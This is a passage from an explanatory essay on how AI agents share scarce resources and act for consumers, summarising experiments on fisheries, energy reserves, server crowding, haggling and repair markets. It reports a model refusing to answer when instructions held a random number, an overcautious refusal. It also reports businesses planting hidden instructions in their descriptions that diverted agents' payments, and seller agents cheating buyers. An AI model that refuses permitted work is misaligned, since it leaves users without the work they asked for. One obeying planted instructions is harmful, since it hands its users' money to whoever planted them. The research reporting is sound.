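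In Braess's example, 4,000 drivers lose 15 minutes each every morning, which adds up to 250,000 hours over a year of 250 working days, with no single event to investigate. A driver's app correctly shows that the fastest journey available takes 80 minutes, but it would not show that everyone would need only 65 minutes without the link. Chiodo and Müller, who propose registers of algorithms so that outsiders can see which systems interact, warn that people may adjust to a pattern that harms them. Drivers would leave home 15 minutes earlier, and after a few years the longer journey would seem normal.

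A short halt would not help these drivers either. A halt can stop a price spiral because each sale triggers the next, and a pause gives slower buyers time to arrive. If the navigation apps went offline for a morning, the jam would return as soon as they came back, because every driver's best route would be the same as before. The city could discover the loss only by closing the link long enough to see how traffic settled without it.

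## Do more capable AI agents share scarce resources better?

Navigation apps and car chargers follow fixed rules, but an AI agent built on a language model can consider whether others will make the same choice. So far, this ability has helped less than one might hope. Stronger models are often better at working out how a resource behaves, but they still crowd onto the same resource when they reason alike, and they carry out selfish instructions more effectively. Most of the experiments use cheaper models, which a firm would probably also choose for running thousands of agents.

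### Emptying the lake

Suppose a lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. Five fishers can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely, because the 50 tonnes they leave grow back to 100. If they take 15 tonnes each, only 25 remain, which grow to 50. Trying to take 15 each again empties the lake in the second month.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on problems of this kind. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents running on the same model talk to each other and decide how much to take from a shared resource. All but the most powerful models of the time failed to sustain the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. The researchers attributed the failures mostly to weak reasoning, and found that communication between the agents was critical to success.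 A replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, confirmed that larger models did better. These results gave some reason to hope that the problem would disappear as models improved.

The problem has not disappeared. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model each manage one user's electricity for 24 rounds. The users shared an energy reserve that regrew like a fish stock, fastest when half full. After using its own battery, each user was 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) short every night, or 11 kWh for all four. The researchers kept this demand fixed and varied how fast the reserve could regrow.

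The agents preserved the shared resource when it could regrow by 11 kWh or more per round, but emptied it in 29 of 30 runs when it could regrow by at most 9.17 kWh. Those 30 runs were split equally between GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, so models from all three companies emptied it.

The missing 1.83 kWh came to only about 0.46 kWh per user, less than 5% of what each used in a night, and the agents were free to switch off some of that use. But over the first 12 rounds they requested, on average, 4% to 48% more than the reserve could regrow, depending on the model. More than 93% of the backup power they had to take from the grid came in the second half of the runs, after their earlier requests had run the reserve down. Each agent was told to keep its own user supplied for the whole run and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity. The agents couldn't talk to each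 other or see what the others had taken.

Selfishness alone does not explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely selfish users would do if they cared about the future to different degrees. If a user values service in the next round at 95% of service now, selfish users preserve the reserve. At 90%, they drain it much as the models did. The difference sounds slight, but it compounds: service ten rounds ahead is worth 60% of today's in one case and 35% in the other. (The calculation considers only simple policies, in which a user always requests, saves and contributes the same fractions, so it is a rough guide.)

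With greater reasoning effort, Gemini's reserve was on average 10% below the level at which it grows fastest, instead of 46% below. GPT and Grok did not improve. The agents were therefore bad at pursuing even their own users' interests, and extra reasoning helped only sometimes.

### Nine agents and two servers

Overfishing destroys the resource itself, but with crowding there can be enough for nearly everyone as long as the agents don't all go to the same place. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gave 16 agents one computing job each and a choice between two servers. The small server handles two jobs per round. The large one handles six, but it is out of service for the first two of the four rounds. The status report is two rounds old, so it still shows the large server as down after it has recovered.

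The agents first had to discover that the large server could recover. In a controlled test where nobody had yet succeeded at that server, agents using GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried it in 1,152 decisions. With a more detailed status report and a 69-word note explaining that the server could recover, 58% of Luna agents and 99% of Haiku agents tried it.

Ezaki and colleagues then told the nine agents whose jobs remained that a request to the large server had just succeeded. This information was true and useful, and in four of the five models tested, all or nearly all of the agents chose the large server. It completed six jobs and rejected three, while the small server sat idle. The two servers together could have completed eight jobs.

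Each of the nine agents had a six in nine chance of success at the large server, but would have been certain to succeed by moving alone to the empty small one. So having all nine at the large server is not an equilibrium. If seven agents use the large server and two the small one, no agent gains by moving. Those at the small server are already certain to succeed. Those at the large server succeed six times in seven, and one that moved would compete with two others for two places, succeeding only two times in three. This split completes all eight jobs that the servers can handle. Perfectly selfish agents could therefore use the servers fully if they knew which of them should go where.

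By the test used for the booking assistants, this looks like a fault, since a developer who sends one agent to the small server helps that agent's user. But if all nine copies get the same correction, they all move to the small server and complete two jobs instead of six, so the correction has to make the copies behave differently from each other.

Randomness could do this. If every agent chose the large server with a probability of 74%, they would complete 7.4 jobs on average, the most that agents choosing independently with the same probability can achieve. Randomising purely in their own interest, they would choose it 81% of the time and complete 7.3. The models didn't randomise enough by themselves. Telling them that nine agents were competing didn't help either, at least with Haiku, whose agents all chose the large server with or without that information. In earlier experiments by the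 same researchers, agents warned that other drivers might follow the same advice still made equally similar choices, because they all drew the same conclusion from the warning.

An unexplained number between 0 and 1 in each agent's instructions did help two of the models. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
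|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol evidently used the number to choose a server. In a separate test, it never chose the small server when the number was below 0.7, but did so in 44 of 66 decisions when it was higher. Nine agents with different numbers therefore spread out, while nine with the same number moved together, sometimes all to the wrong server. Sol sent almost the same share of requests to the large server in both cases (160 and 158 of 216), and only the distribution within each group changed. Gemini's problem was different because it favoured the small server, but the numbers helped it too.

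Haiku ignored the numbers unless the instructions explained how to use them. When a rule sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to the small server and the rest to the large one, Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and completed about 7.5 jobs. When the instructions contained a number, Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model, refused to answer in a third of cases.

Sol's agents crowded together, and so did Opus's, even though both models, unlike Luna, reasoned before answering. But crowding does not always matter. With only six jobs left, or one more round before the deadline, Haiku's agents still all chose the large server and lost nothing.

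### Can more intelligence make crowding worse?

Johnson (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*. Seven agents repeatedly compete for between one and six places. An agent scores a point if it tries for a place when there are enough, or holds back when there are not. Each agent's language model uses the number of agents that tried in recent rounds to predict how many will try in the next. A separate program converts this prediction into the agent's probability of trying.

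Johnson compares five kinds of population. In the simplest, every agent tries for a place with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents, so with seven agents and two places, each tries two times in seven on average. The more elaborate populations combine different models, learning by trial and error, and a tendency to group with similar agents. When there were places for fewer than about half the agents, the simplest population had the fewest overloads. Above that point, the most elaborate ones did best. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give the cars identical, cheap software, but that with five stations it should invest in varied models that learn.

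The design doesn't support the title well. The agents use GPT-2 and similar models with 124 to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which are tiny compared with current assistants. The populations differ in variety, learning and grouping, but no experiment compares a smarter model with a less smart one. The agents learn only by adjusting a single number in small random steps, and Johnson wrote the rules that group them.

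The simplest population also has an unfair advantage, because its agents set their probability of trying for a place using the true number of places and agents, which the elaborate agents never see. With one place, the simplest population overloads the system in about 26% of rounds, compared with 91.5% for the most elaborate. But a clever agent that knew the number of places and agents could copy the simple rule, so the experiment is better evidence for telling agents the capacity than for making them less intelligent.

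Johnson also reports that some individuals profit while the group fails, with a win rate of 84% in the same one-place setting. But the resource was overloaded in at least 91.5% of those rounds, so these agents scored nearly all their points by staying away from it and rarely got to use it.

For large models, Johnson relies on a single paragraph in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* about Mori and Johnson (2026). In that experiment, three or four agents played a similar game, knowing the capacity. With four agents and two places, large models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) caused overloads in 72.5% of rounds and smaller models in 53.8%. If each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to try for a place, overloads would have been expected in 31.25% of rounds, because three or more agents would try in 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes.

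Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities that the instructions gave the agents. With three agents and one place, groups of cautious agents caused overloads in 25% of rounds, compared with 89% for groups of optimists. Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. Overloads occurred in 72.5% of rounds in the large-model runs with four agents, but the paper places 19 of the 20 agents from those runs in a category whose members took part in overloads in only 21% of rounds on average.

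Comparing the agents with a coin toss is also misleading, because they were told to maximise their own points, not to avoid overloads. If four agents all maximise their own points and try with the same probability, that probability is about 65%, and overloads occur in 57% of rounds. The small models did slightly better than this and the large ones did worse. The scoring therefore accounts for much of the gap between the models and the coin.

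All this is weak evidence that intelligence makes crowding worse. In the server experiment, which is more convincing, the stronger models did about as badly as the weaker ones. Anthropic's experiment with incompatible instructions, described earlier, suggests the opposite, since its newest model was by far the best at reaching a truce.

### Agents that do as they are told

Users also differ in what they want from an agent, and a capable agent will follow selfish instructions. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked six models to write equal numbers of "collective" and "exploitative" strategies for repeated games. The researchers turned the strategies into programs, which could play in groups of up to 256 without calling the model at every move.

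In one of the games, each agent has one unit per round to keep or contribute. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the agents. If everybody contributes, each gets 2, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. But an agent gets back only half of the unit it contributes in a group of four, and about 0.03 of it in a group of 64. Of the other two games, one involves a shared stock that can run out, and the other involves a disaster that the group prevents if half of its members contribute.

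Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tend to copy whoever earns most, both in which model they use and in what they ask of it. With groups of 64, exploitative programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 were the most common at the end of 298 of 300 simulations, and the populations achieved between 5% and 20% of the possible gain in welfare, depending on the game. With groups of four, a collective attitude prevailed in all 100 simulations of the shared-stock game, and the populations achieved 73% of the possible gain. Small groups did better because a group of four quite often consists entirely of cooperative agents, whose success then attracts imitators. This almost never happens in a group of 64.

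Claude's exploitative programs probably won because they hardly ever cooperated, which is roughly what the users had asked for. When most users wanted exploitation, two older models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, produced better results in the shared-stock game. Mistral's result is hardly a point in its favour, though, because it wrote much the same programs whatever the user asked for. When every user wanted collective behaviour, however, Claude was the only model to reach the best possible result in that game at every group size.

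*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) gives a simpler example of obedience. Its agents, which used Gemini Pro, bid for a resource and received shares in proportion to their bids, as in the billing contest. They converged on the game's equilibrium when told to maximise their own payoff in the current round and ignore later rounds.

Some failures came from faulty coordination, not selfishness. In the disaster game, GPT-5 Mini did very badly in groups of 16 or more. Some of its programs invented a rota, for example with even-numbered players contributing in even rounds, although the instructions ruled out such schedules. When other players didn't follow the rota, which they knew nothing about, these programs punished them by no longer contributing.

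These simulations assume that users can see what other users' agents earn, and they leave out brand loyalty and communication between agents. Willis and colleagues treat the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast. They suggest that developers could build some concern for the group into their models. But as with the booking assistants, a developer who did this alone might lose customers to less scrupulous competitors.

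### Paying to prevent an impossible disaster

An agent can also cooperate when it has no good reason to. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player contributed 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool reached 120 units, the players kept what they had left. If it fell short, a disaster destroyed everything they had left with probability *p*.

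A fair share is 20 units. If everyone contributes that much, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, which averages 40(1 − *p*). Contributing is therefore better for the group when *p* is above one half. When *p* is 10%, a group that contributes nothing averages 36 units per player, and when *p* is zero, every contribution is wasted.

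The table below shows how groups of six copies of each model behaved. The second column comes from a version in which each player was told that only its own final payoff mattered. The last two columns cover all risk levels under the original instructions, where the best possible average was 25.5 units.

| Model | Paid at zero risk | Paid at zero risk, told to maximise own payoff | Games that reached the target | Average units kept |
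|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 5.0 |

When there was no risk of disaster, three models still contributed about a fair share, and Grok contributed nearly twice that. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing, but it contributed a fair share when there was any risk. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target half the time when the risk was 90% and never when it was 10%.

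Most models still paid at zero risk when Huynh and colleagues replaced phrases such as "climate account" with neutral ones, so moral wording was not the main reason they paid. Lack of understanding doesn't fully explain it either. In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which strategy earned more at each level of risk, but their contributions barely changed. They seem to have habitually paid an equal share. This works very well at high risk, where Gemini's groups did as well as possible.

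A habit becomes a problem when the other players don't share it. Qwen's agents typically contributed their share for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so their groups almost always just missed the target. Groups of six Gemini agents never missed it, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of the six, they succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents could have made up the shortfall by contributing slightly more before the last round. Grok and Qwen also kept contributing after the target had become impossible to reach, adding another 11 to 12 units on average in groups with players who never contributed.

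These results partly weaken the warning from Willis and colleagues, because they suggest that competition doesn't always favour the most selfish agent. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of users who copied higher earners. In a single group of six, this copying favoured Qwen, which contributed least, and groups reached the target less often. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, it favoured Gemini, which tended to contribute its fair share, at moderate and high risk. But these users could choose only between models, while the users in Willis and colleagues' study could also demand that their agents exploit others.

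### Agents that can talk, make contracts or answer to a supervisor

The agents in these experiments could not talk to each other, except in GovSim. Talking should solve the server problem, because once seven agents agree to use the large server and two the small one, no agent gains by breaking the agreement. But reaching that agreement is harder than it seems.

In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked honest agents to arrange meetings between a professor and students or teaching assistants. When all agents used GPT-5.4, booking one meeting between a student and the professor took an average of 162 messages, mostly because the agents kept thanking each other after they had finished. When a Claude Opus 4.8 agent had to find a time for three or more assistants, it always failed if it handled each conversation separately. With access to all its conversations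 at once, it succeeded in 90% of runs with seven assistants. A group chat greatly reduced the number of messages, but agents still talked over one another.

They were also easy to mislead. In another test, an agent falsely claimed that someone's existing appointment had been cancelled, and GPT-5.4 agents accepted the claim and changed their plans in every run. An agent that needs a place on the large server could presumably also lie about its deadline.

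When agents gain by breaking a promise, talk is not enough, and they would need contracts with penalties. In the contribution game with 64 agents, an agent that breaks its promise gains about 0.97 units per round, so the penalty would have to be larger than that. In the energy game, a contract could limit each user to about 2.3 kWh a night, a quarter of what the reserve can regrow. Somebody would have to meter the withdrawals, since the agents can't see them. None of these experiments tested binding contracts between agents, but *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) cites related studies of elected leaders, sanctions and reputation among language-model agents.

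Penalties also work only if agents respond to incentives. Most of Huynh and colleagues' agents contributed about the same whether the risk of losing everything was 10% or 100%, so there is little reason to expect them to respond sensibly to a fine. For such agents, it would be safer to enforce the contract in software, for instance by collecting each contribution automatically.

A supervisor could solve the server problem without any agreement between the agents: a simple scheduler that sees all nine jobs can send seven to one server and two to the other. Ezaki and colleagues propose giving this task to a coordinating AI and comparing it with such a scheduler. The comparison is sensible because the task needs so little intelligence.

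Checking each agent's decisions separately would miss most of these failures, because a request for 2.75 kWh or for a place at a working server looks reasonable. Monitoring the resource itself would work better. In the energy experiment with the slowest regrowth, the average reserve fell below the level at which it regrows fastest between rounds 5 and 7, and the runs that emptied the reserve did so around rounds 14 to 20, depending on the model. A supervisor would have had at least seven rounds to intervene. The supervisor would also have to measure what users get, not just whether the group succeeds. Grok's groups reached the collective-risk target in every game, but their members kept only 5 of their 40 units on average.

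## Would an AI agent of one's own protect an ordinary consumer?

Ordinary consumers are usually the weaker party when they deal with automated processes. One program sets the price, another decides on the refund, and a chatbot answers the complaint. An AI agent could give consumers some of the same speed and persistence. It would probably help most with comparing confusing offers and doing tedious chores. It would help less with haggling, because the other side can use an agent too, and users may not be able to tell how well their agent has done or whose interests it serves.

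### Cheaper searching, comparing and haggling

The hopeful case rests on transaction costs, which are the time, effort and money it takes to use a market at all. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a book chapter from 2025, argue that AI agents can cut these costs dramatically. Learning prices, negotiating terms and checking that the other side keeps its promises are all tasks that software can do very cheaply. (The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that transaction costs shape how firms and markets are organised.)

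Suppose shops charge anything from $400 to $500 for the same washing machine, with every price in between equally likely, and each quote takes $6 worth of the buyer's time. The lowest of *n* quotes averages 400 + 100/(*n* + 1) dollars. A third quote lowers this by $8.33 and a fourth by only $5, so a buyer who decides in advance how many quotes to get stops at three. The machine then costs $425 on average, plus $18 worth of time. An agent that collects 19 quotes for a few cents brings the average price down to $405 and saves the buyer that time.

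Agents could also help where companies profit from customers' mistakes. Many people choose phone contracts that don't fit their usage, and an agent that knew their habits could choose better. An agent also has more time to negotiate than a person does. It can approach dozens of landlords about a summer rental more than a year ahead and keep all the conversations going.

All this requires the agent to know what its user wants. That is easy when the user is buying a washing machine but hard when they are buying a home, because they may care about the commute, the light, the schools and much else. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economist Annie Liang in which imperfect AI copies of people search for partners on their behalf. In the model, if enough traits matter, a person does better by meeting two candidates face to face than by letting the copy search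 an unlimited number.

Shahidi and colleagues warn about congestion too. In the washing-machine example, shops would have to answer 19 requests for every sale instead of three, and in the simulated contractor market described earlier, this kind of congestion wiped out most of the gains once every customer had an agent. The economists also expect companies to make their prices harder to understand as agents get better at understanding them. Many in their field once predicted that the internet would make prices for the same product converge, but that largely didn't happen.

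### Sellers adapt to the agent

Testing a shopping agent on fixed offers can be misleading, because sellers will choose their offers with the agent in mind. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) simulated two sellers of a subscription. Each chose one of three markups and one of three ways to present its terms, from plain rules to quantities that the buyer had to convert. No fees were hidden. A language model then chose an offer, given either a calculator or the correct total prices.

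The calculator version picked the best offer 84% of the time, and the version that saw the totals only 69% of the time. When every combination of seller choices was equally common, buyers were better off with the calculator. Ning then worked out which patterns of seller behaviour would be equilibria. In the equilibrium that was worst for buyers, they gained 53 units with the version that saw the totals and only 33 with the calculator version. An agent that usually picks the best offer can still make its mistakes in the cases where sellers profit most from them.

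The ranking is uncertain, because the advantage of showing totals ranged from −13 to +34 units when Ning repeated the calculation on resampled data. The sellers' behaviour is also calculated rather than observed, so the study doesn't show that real sellers would find these weaknesses. It still shows why a high accuracy score is not enough to recommend an agent.

Even an agent that makes no mistakes can weaken competition. Suppose 100 customers each need a caterer and have two to choose from. A meal costs the caterer $20 and is worth $100 to a customer if it suits the guests, and nothing otherwise. Both caterers suit 25 of the customers, only the first suits another 25, only the second suits another 25, and neither suits the last 25. If customers can't tell in advance, they buy from whoever is cheaper, and competition pushes the price down to $20. Half the meals suit the guests, so the customers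 gain 50 × $100 − 100 × $20 = $3,000 in total.

Now suppose agents find out in advance which caterer suits whom. Nobody buys an unsuitable meal, and the total gain available to customers and caterers rises to 75 × $80 = $6,000. But each caterer can make about $2,000 by charging almost $100 to the 25 customers who have no alternative, so neither will settle for less. That leaves at most about $2,000 for the customers, who are worse off than before even though the total gain has doubled.

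*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) finds both effects in a much more general model. Making search easier helps consumers or at least does not harm them, but making it more informative can hurt them by weakening competition. The paper also finds a problem with shared feedback. If a marketplace records only that an agent rejected a caterer, and not which requirement the caterer failed to meet, later customers may avoid caterers that would have suited them.

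### Whose agent is it?

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between "bring-your-own" and "bowling-shoe" agents. A bring-your-own agent works for its user in many shops and keeps the user's preferences from one to the next. A bowling-shoe agent comes from the platform that hosts the sale, like the shoes that customers borrow at a bowling alley. It is convenient and can use the platform's data, so it may well work better there. But it may ignore cheaper offers elsewhere or steer the user towards products that earn the platform more.

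Suppose a kettle costs $40 in a small shop, and finding that shop takes $12 worth of a person's time. If a platform's agent immediately offers the same kettle for $50, that is still a good deal, since the shop's kettle comes to $52 with the search included. The platform can overcharge by up to $12 before its users have a reason to look elsewhere. If users have their own agent that checks other shops for a few cents, the platform can overcharge by only a few cents.

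This gives platforms a reason to keep outside agents away, and the law on whether they may do so is still developing. In March 2026 Amazon won a court order against Perplexity, whose browser Comet includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. A federal appeals court lifted the order on 4 August (Rijo 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges treated the assistant as a tool and held that the user accesses Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the computer-crime laws it had relied on. The court left this ruling in place in September (MediaPost 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service, and the case has gone back to the lower court.

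A bring-your-own agent is also some company's product. Comet runs on the user's computer, but its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets its instructions from there. Shahidi and colleagues think that some agents may be free and earn their money from advertising, and their makers would then face the same temptation to steer. (One of the chapter's five authors works for Amazon, though the chapter is frank about steering by platforms.)

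### Why a company can live with a bad chatbot

On a pessimistic view, automation will favour companies even if their customers have equally good AI, because companies can average out its mistakes over many cases. Suppose a company's chatbot handles a million complaints a year, saves $5 on each and wrongly refuses 2% of them, or 20,000. If each wrong refusal costs the company $100 in lost business, the company loses $2 million but saves $5 million, so it keeps the chatbot. If each wrong refusal also costs the customer $500, those 20,000 customers lose $10 million in total.

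Customers can't average out their own agents' mistakes this way. Suppose an agent wins its user an extra $40 in an insurance dispute but has a 1% chance of making a mistake that costs $3,000. The average gain is $10, so a company with a million such disputes would gladly accept the risk, but someone who has one dispute every few years may sensibly decline it.

The chatbot's limits also matter most to the people with the worst problems. A company can't give it much power, because customers might trick it into handing out refunds, so it can explain how to restart a router but can't undo an unusual billing error. The company may keep human staff for its most valuable customers, since losing them would be expensive. Once many customers send agents, companies will design their service around them, so people who would rather phone will need an agent too, and everyone will be paying AI companies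 to handle work that AI created.

The maker of a consumer agent could take on the user's risk, because it also has millions of users. It could promise to pay for the agent's mistakes and add their average cost to the price. In the insurance dispute that cost is $30 (1% of $3,000), which would leave the user with a certain gain of $10. Some companies also gain more when customers give up than the argument about risk implies. Suppose 1,000 people want to cancel a $10 monthly subscription, and a long exchange with a chatbot makes 400 of them put it off for a month. The company earns $4,000 from the delay. An agent will not give up, so the company earns nothing by prolonging the exchange. As with AI-written insurance appeals, people who would otherwise have given up gain the most.

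Which effect is larger depends on how long customers spend with chatbots, how many reach a person, and how often an agent succeeds in cancelling. The consumer-agent experiments described below measured purchases and prices instead, so the pessimistic case remains a prediction.

### What happened when agents went to market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents negotiated with one another for a week without consulting anyone, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Of the participants, 46% said they would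 pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market without exchanging any goods. In two of the four markets, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, or the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the average price of about $20. In the most striking case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

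The participants did not seem to notice, and rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair). Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic sells the stronger model at a higher price, but random assignment makes the differences in deal prices fairly convincing.

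In Project Deal, every agent could see the same small market. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when agents first have to find a seller. In their simulation, built at Microsoft, agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as a particular dish and live music, and gained nothing unless the seller provided all of them.

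When the simulation gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search function they did worse, though still better than someone who simply chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents often didn't compare offers at all, whereas the washing-machine example assumed that an agent with 19 quotes would pick the lowest. They accepted the first offer they received in 60–100% of cases and hardly ever the third, so a restaurant that wants their business has more reason to answer faster than to cut its prices.

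Some models were also easy to cheat. Businesses in the simulation could invent awards, spread rumours about competitors or hide instructions to the agent in their own descriptions. Hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the cheating business when customers used GPT-4o or small open models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly. People who use a cheap or free agent may still get one closer to the weaker models.

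Customers are most exposed when the seller knows better than they do what they need, as a mechanic or a dentist does. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both sides of such a market, with four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a small or a big problem and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. A small repair costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while a big repair costs 6 and fixes both. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

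Erlei and Meub compared 16-round markets with an earlier experiment in which people had played by nearly the same rules. AI buyers earned more than human buyers in 12 of 16 comparisons. But in eight of those 12, the sellers' agents were told to care about fairness or about the buyer's gains as well as their own, an instruction few businesses would give. AI buyers did better than people in three of four comparisons when the sellers' agents had no stated goal, but in only one of four when those agents were told to maximise their own earnings.

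Sellers' agents that weren't instructed to care about the buyer also cheated more than people had. They gave the small repair to at least 87% of buyers with a big problem, while human sellers did so to 36–73%. The buyers' agents did little to stop this because they looked mainly at the price. In one version, buyers could recognise sellers who had cheated them before, yet they kept coming back and earned about half of what they would have got by staying away.

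### When haggling moves money and when it destroys value

A lower price is a gain for the buyer and an equal loss for the seller, so the price cancels out when one adds up everybody's gains, as Ning shows. The total gain is the value of the goods to the people who get them, minus what it took to produce and sell them. Haggling therefore only moves money between buyer and seller as long as the same sale takes place. It destroys value if it uses up time and computing power, prevents a sale that would have benefited both sides, or makes the product worse.

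Suppose a bicycle is worth $150 to the buyer and $50 to the seller, and without agents they settle on $100, so each gains $50. An agent costs $5 and moves the price by $15 in its user's favour if the other side has no agent. If both have one, the price stays at $100. The gains are as follows, with the buyer's first:

| | Seller has no agent | Seller has an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer has no agent** | 50, 50 | 35, 60 |
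| **Buyer has an agent** | 60, 35 | 45, 45 |

Each side does better with an agent, whatever the other does. Both therefore pay for one, the price is the same as it would be without agents, and each side is $5 worse off. This is the same dilemma as the booking assistants', except that part of the combined $10 loss is income for the companies that supply the agents.

The prices in Project Deal show a similar pattern. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the seller's advantage of $2.68 and the buyer's of $2.45 nearly cancel, so the price rises by only 23 cents. But agents also save time, and if each spares its user $8 worth of haggling over the bicycle, both sides end up with $53 and the agents are worth buying. The case for agents that bargain with each other therefore depends more on the effort they save than on the discounts they win.

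Sales can also fail because users make their agents too stubborn. Negotiators have long known that it helps to send someone who isn't desperate to reach a deal. Hadfield and Koh point out that users could set an AI agent's preferences much more freely than they could choose a human negotiator's, and warn of a "race to the bottom". Suppose a moderate agent accepts an even split of the $100 that the bicycle sale creates, and a tough one insists on $75. If a tough agent meets a moderate one, the sale goes through and their users get $75 and $25. Two tough agents can't agree, so the sale fails and neither user gets anything. If half of all users choose the tough setting, both settings earn $37.50 on average, so nobody gains by switching. A quarter of the sales then fail, although each would have left both sides better off.

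Hard bargaining can also lower the quality of what the buyer gets. In Erlei and Meub's repair market, suppose buyers can check which repair they received. A seller that charges 3 for the small repair and 7 for the big one earns 1 either way, so it has no reason to cheat. Buyers then gain 7 or 3, depending on their problem, or 5 on average. When the sellers' agents were instructed to maximise their own earnings, the AI buyers pushed prices down to about 3 for the small repair and less than 6 for the big one. A seller loses money on every big repair at that price, so it does only small ones. These fail half the time, and the buyer's average gain drops to 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2. The seller still earns 1, so no one gains the 3 points that the buyer loses.

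### Who ends up worst off?

People without an agent don't always lose when others get one. If a shop charges everyone the same price, agents that compare shops force it to compete, and customers who never compare prices benefit too. But when a company earns money from inattention, customers without agents can end up paying more. Suppose a company needs $4,000 a month from 100 customers to cover its costs. Each pays $30, plus $10 in fees that a careful person could avoid. If 80 of them get agents that avoid the fees, the company has to raise the basic price to $38. Those 80 now pay $38 and the other 20 pay $48. Once the last 20 have agents, everyone pays $40 again, plus the cost of the agent, and anyone who gives up their agent pays $50.

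This supports the pessimists' claim that once some people use agents, the rest must use them too. But it assumes the fees covered real costs. If the fees were pure profit, competition could stop the company from raising its basic price, and the agents would leave customers better off.

People with a weak agent may lose less on each deal than people with no agent, but they are less likely to do anything about it. Someone without an agent can see the extra fees on the bill, while the Haiku users in Project Deal could not have seen their loss without knowing what Opus would have got for the same bicycle. The gap between weak and strong agents could grow with the sums at stake. Shahidi and colleagues note that if an agent performs better with more computing power, its price may rise with the importance of the deal, and wealthier people could then buy better representation for the deals that matter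 most.

An agent that serves someone else can help or harm its user. In the kettle example, a user with little time is better off with the platform's biased agent than with none, as long as the overcharge stays below the $12 worth of time that a search would take. But people who used to check prices may stop because they trust the agent. If it then charges them $60 for the $40 kettle, they are $8 worse off than if they had searched for themselves, and they have no reason to suspect it.

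## Could harmful equilibria spread through the whole economy and become permanent?

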